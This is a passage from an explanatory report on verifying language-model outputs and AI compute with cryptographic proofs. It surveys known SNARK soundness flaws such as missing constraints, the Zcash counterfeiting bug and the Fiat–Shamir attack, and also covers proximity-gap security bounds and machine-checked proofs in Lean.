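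Rules between rival countries are harder to verify because the party under suspicion owns the data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify. According to the paper, totals such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing power used for inference would probably not be enough. Proofs of individual replies would provide more detailed evidence without requiring the verifying country to trust the other side's chips.

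No major provider appears to attach proofs to a commercial language model's replies. Attestable, which former StarkWare employees and others founded in July 2025, may be the closest to selling this service. It raised nearly $20 million before it had a product, according to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*, and launched in August 2026. noze reports that its prover runs on a single H100 and accepts up to 16,000 tokens, about 16 times FlashProve's window. Attestable converts matrix products to 8-bit integers but says that it proves the non-linear steps in floating point, which could bring the proved model closer to the one that providers already serve. Its reported speeds are alpha results, and its code was still unpublished in early November, so an auditor could not yet examine what statement its proofs establish.

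## How could a false claim pass verification?

The clinic's audit assumed that a valid proof means a true statement, which depends on three things. The mathematical problems behind the proof system must be as hard as its designers believe. The protocol (the sequence of messages and checks) must be as sound as they claim. And the code must carry out that protocol on a circuit that describes the intended computation. Most known mistakes are in code, but a mistake in any of the three could let a verifier accept a false statement, with no sign of the error in the proof.

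### Missing constraints

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities reported in SNARK systems between 2018 and 2024. Most came from security audits of blockchain software, such as rollups and private currencies.

| Where the flaw was | Vulnerabilities | Broke soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 99 | 94 |
| Proof-system software | 23 | 17 |
| Application code around the proof | 13 | 11 |
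| Compilers that translate circuits | 6 | 2 |

In 95 of the 99 circuit flaws, the developer left out a constraint. Circuit code contains both instructions for computing the witness and equations that the verifier checks, and the two can look alike. A dishonest prover can ignore the instructions, so only the equations restrict it. In the neuron example, a circuit without the range check on the quotient would let the prover submit 42 instead of 10.

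Ordinary testing rarely finds such a gap, because tests run an honest prover, which submits 10 and gets the right answer. Each constraint also adds to proving time, so developers have a reason to remove any that look redundant. In 34 of the 99 cases, the developer had mistranslated the program's logic into equations. In 25, the circuit did not restrict its inputs, sometimes because the developer expected another part of the system to do so.

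Chaliasos and colleagues found no public record of a criminal attack on a SNARK, but they note that zero knowledge can make an attack hard to detect. Their sample also reflects what auditors know how to look for. A later audit, in May 2026, found a critical flaw in the proof circuit of Zcash's Orchard pool, and developers then fixed it (Miller, 2026, *Zcash Developers Successfully Address Critical Vulnerability*).

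Proof systems for language models are exposed to the same mistake, because the prover supplies the result of nearly every division, square root and rounding, and the system then has to check it. The public zkLLM code lacked a check of this kind, and it accepted altered weights when Xia and colleagues tested it. Solberg's Sable addresses the problem with a proof, for each building block of the circuit, that exactly one output satisfies its equations. Those proofs are on paper, so they do not rule out an error in the software.

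### The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

Code can also follow a published protocol faithfully and still be unsound because the protocol itself is wrong. Zcash's original proof system was a variant of Pinocchio from a 2014 paper co-written by several of Zerocash's designers. The paper's setup procedure generated extra parameters that honest provers did not need. A dishonest prover who had them could get around one of the verifier's checks and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another. On Zcash, an attacker could have used this flaw to create counterfeit coins.

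The software left the extra parameters out of the files it sent to users, but they remained in the public record of the setup ceremony. Anyone who had downloaded that record could have forged proofs, even though the participants had destroyed their secrets as planned.

The Electric Coin Company (2019), the company behind Zcash, explains why the flaw survived for years. The 2014 paper had no security proof of its own and relied on its similarity to Pinocchio, which had one. Bryan Parno, one of Pinocchio's designers, found a different mistake in the paper in 2015. The company's cryptographers later tried to write a proof and still missed the flaw.

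Ariel Gabizon, who later helped design PLONK, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk, as Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. For the next eight months only four people at the company knew. They took the ceremony record offline and said someone had deleted it by accident. In October 2018, as part of a planned upgrade, they moved Zcash to Groth16, which several independent security proofs support. They disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

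The company found no sign of counterfeiting. Its main evidence is that the total value in the hidden accounts never fell below zero, as it would have if people had withdrawn more than they had paid in. This test would have missed counterfeit withdrawals too small to push the total below zero, but the company also looked for other traces of an attack.

### When a circuit contains the hash

*How to Prove False Statements*, published in January 2025 by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes a weakness that is not specific to one system. Cryptographers already knew that the Fiat–Shamir transform could fail for contrived protocols. The paper showed that it can also fail for a standard protocol based on GKR.

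For any hash function the protocol might use, the three researchers could construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement. The circuit computes that hash itself, so values inside it can depend on challenges the prover is not supposed to foresee. They also showed that any circuit has a counterpart that computes the same function but allows a proof of a false statement, so running a circuit on test inputs cannot show that it is safe.

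SafetyNets, zkCNN and zkGPT all use GKR, and Sable uses it for its lookups. The attack doesn't apply to them directly, because it needs a circuit written for the purpose, and a language model's circuit doesn't need to compute a hash. But a provider that writes both the circuit and the verifier could hide a hash computation in the circuit. The clinic should therefore want a circuit that comes from a public compiler or that someone independent has read.

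Designers can block the attack by choosing a hash that takes more layers of gates to compute than the circuit has. This is harder with recursion, because the circuit must compute hashes to check another proof. The outer proof could use a different hash from the inner one, but Solberg keeps the same function at every level of Sable's planned recursion to avoid relying on a second hash. An auditor who supplies the random numbers live does not need the hash to generate them, but cannot then use the proof to convince anyone else.

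In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the result will lead to practical attacks. He calls the vulnerable cases less strange than earlier ones but still highly contrived. His assessment seems right for a language model whose circuit anyone can read.

### What a security level means

Even a correct protocol rests on assumptions about what an attacker can compute. At the price Thaler gives for SHA-1 hashes, breaking a system with 80 bits of security would cost about $3 billion, and breaking one with 103 bits about $25 quadrillion. The $3 billion attack might be worthwhile against a rollup that holds more than that, but not for faking one reply to the clinic.

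In hash-based systems such as Sable, FlashProve and STARKs, most of the bits of security come from opening the stretched lists at random places. A dishonest prover can commit to a list that is not a stretched version of anything. If that list matches no genuine stretched list in more than a fraction *a* of places, then, as with spot checks, *k* random openings all miss the fraud with probability at most *aᵏ*.

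The number of openings a system needs depends on how small a value of *a* its designers can justify. For lists stretched to twice their length, as in Sable, the main possibilities are as follows.

| Basis for the analysis | *a* | Bits per opening | Openings for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one genuine list can be this close | 0.75 | 0.42 | 241 |
| Proven limit, the "Johnson radius" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 200 |
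| Conjectured limit, called "capacity" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |

Verifiers save work by using random numbers to merge many lists into one and testing only the result. This is safe if lists far from any genuine list almost never merge into one close to a genuine list, a property called a proximity gap. Mathematicians had proved this property up to the Johnson radius, but many developers assumed that it held almost up to capacity, which halves the number of openings. Mohnblatt (2025) estimates in *Proximity Gaps* that moving a system from this assumption to proven bounds roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly changes proving time.

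### What happened to the conjectures

In November 2025, three papers released within a week showed that the conjecture fails close to capacity. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three versions of it, which were the basis for the parameters of widely used proximity tests. A second paper, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), came partly from StarkWare, which uses such tests in its products. Mohnblatt calculated that moving to the nearest parameters that nobody had refuted would make proofs 2 to 3 per cent larger, though those parameters were still unproven.

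The Ethereum Foundation announced a prize, worth $1 million according to the podcast Zero Knowledge, for settling the remaining questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) describes what was still open.

Part of the answer came in September 2026. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to list every genuine message close to a damaged one, for damage almost up to capacity, when the field is the integers modulo a prime. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) builds on this method to prove a strong form of the proximity gap in the same fields, at any fixed distance below capacity.

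This comes close to what developers had assumed, but it does not yet justify their parameters. In Jeronimo's bound, the chance of a bad merge can grow as a power of the list's length, with an exponent that depends on the distance from capacity. Sable also draws its random numbers from a field built on a small prime field, a case the theorem as stated does not cover. According to *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026), later work has ruled out a general bound of this kind for some binary fields.

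Solberg uses only proven bounds, not the conjecture. At half a bit each, Sable's 153 openings contribute at most about 76 bits of security. The prover must also solve a hash puzzle, which takes about 2³⁰ attempts, before learning which places it must open. An honest prover solves the puzzle once, but a cheating prover must solve it again each time it wants new places. Including those 30 bits, Solberg puts the error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or 103 bits of security, if the hash behaves like a random function. That exceeds the Ethereum Foundation's interim target of 100 bits for virtual machines, but not the 128 bits it wants by the end of 2026. Under the old conjecture, Sable could have claimed the same level with about half as many openings and much smaller proofs.

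Merging lists also weakens the proven bounds. With one random number per list, the chance of a bad merge can be as high as the list's length divided by the size of the field. In practice, a proof can lose 20 to 30 bits of security this way, which designers recover with a larger field or a harder puzzle. Chiesa and colleagues replace the random number with a random linear expression, α + βx, whose value changes along the list. For a list of about a million places and a 128-bit field, their bound on the error is about 2⁻¹²², compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁸ for the usual method. In exchange, the guarantee can miss one place in the list, which has almost no effect on security.

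### Machine-checked proofs

Human reviewers missed the Zcash flaw for years, so some teams now have a computer check security proofs. In the proof assistant Lean, the author writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program checks every step.

Anthropic's team and its collaborators proved FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so the clinic would normally use a faster one written in C++. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but no theorem connects the C++ verifier to the protocol. The clinic could also run the Lean verifier on a disputed reply.

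The team tested the prover but did not formally verify it. This matters less to the clinic than to the provider. A sound verifier rejects false statements whatever software produced the proof, but a bug in how the prover generates its random padding could leak the provider's weights. Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

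The company Succinct encountered the same difficulty with VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. Its paper had about 30 pages of new arguments that nobody outside had reviewed. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the team used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to translate the main theorems into Lean and prove them. The team spent one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof often takes ten times as long. The work exposed an error that made no difference in practice. The paper had claimed perfect zero knowledge for a protocol that leaks a negligible amount.

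Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and Lean rejected any that were wrong. The definitions and theorem statements took most of the human effort, because Lean cannot check whether they mean what the author intended. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", which can turn a claim like "every lock has a key" into "one key opens every lock". It also defined dishonest provers that knew less than a real attacker would. A theorem about such provers can be valid and still offer no protection against real attackers. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave the proofs to the model.

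Formal proofs can also depend on assumptions that Lean accepts without checking. The Ethereum Foundation read the Lean proofs for Succinct's virtual machine, SP1, and found four such axioms, one of which assumes that a particular feature of the simulated processor is switched off. If an axiom is false, the proofs that depend on it no longer guarantee their conclusions. In FlashProve-Next, Song makes such assumptions easier to audit by labelling each technical claim as checked by Lean, proved on paper, assumed or measured by experiment.
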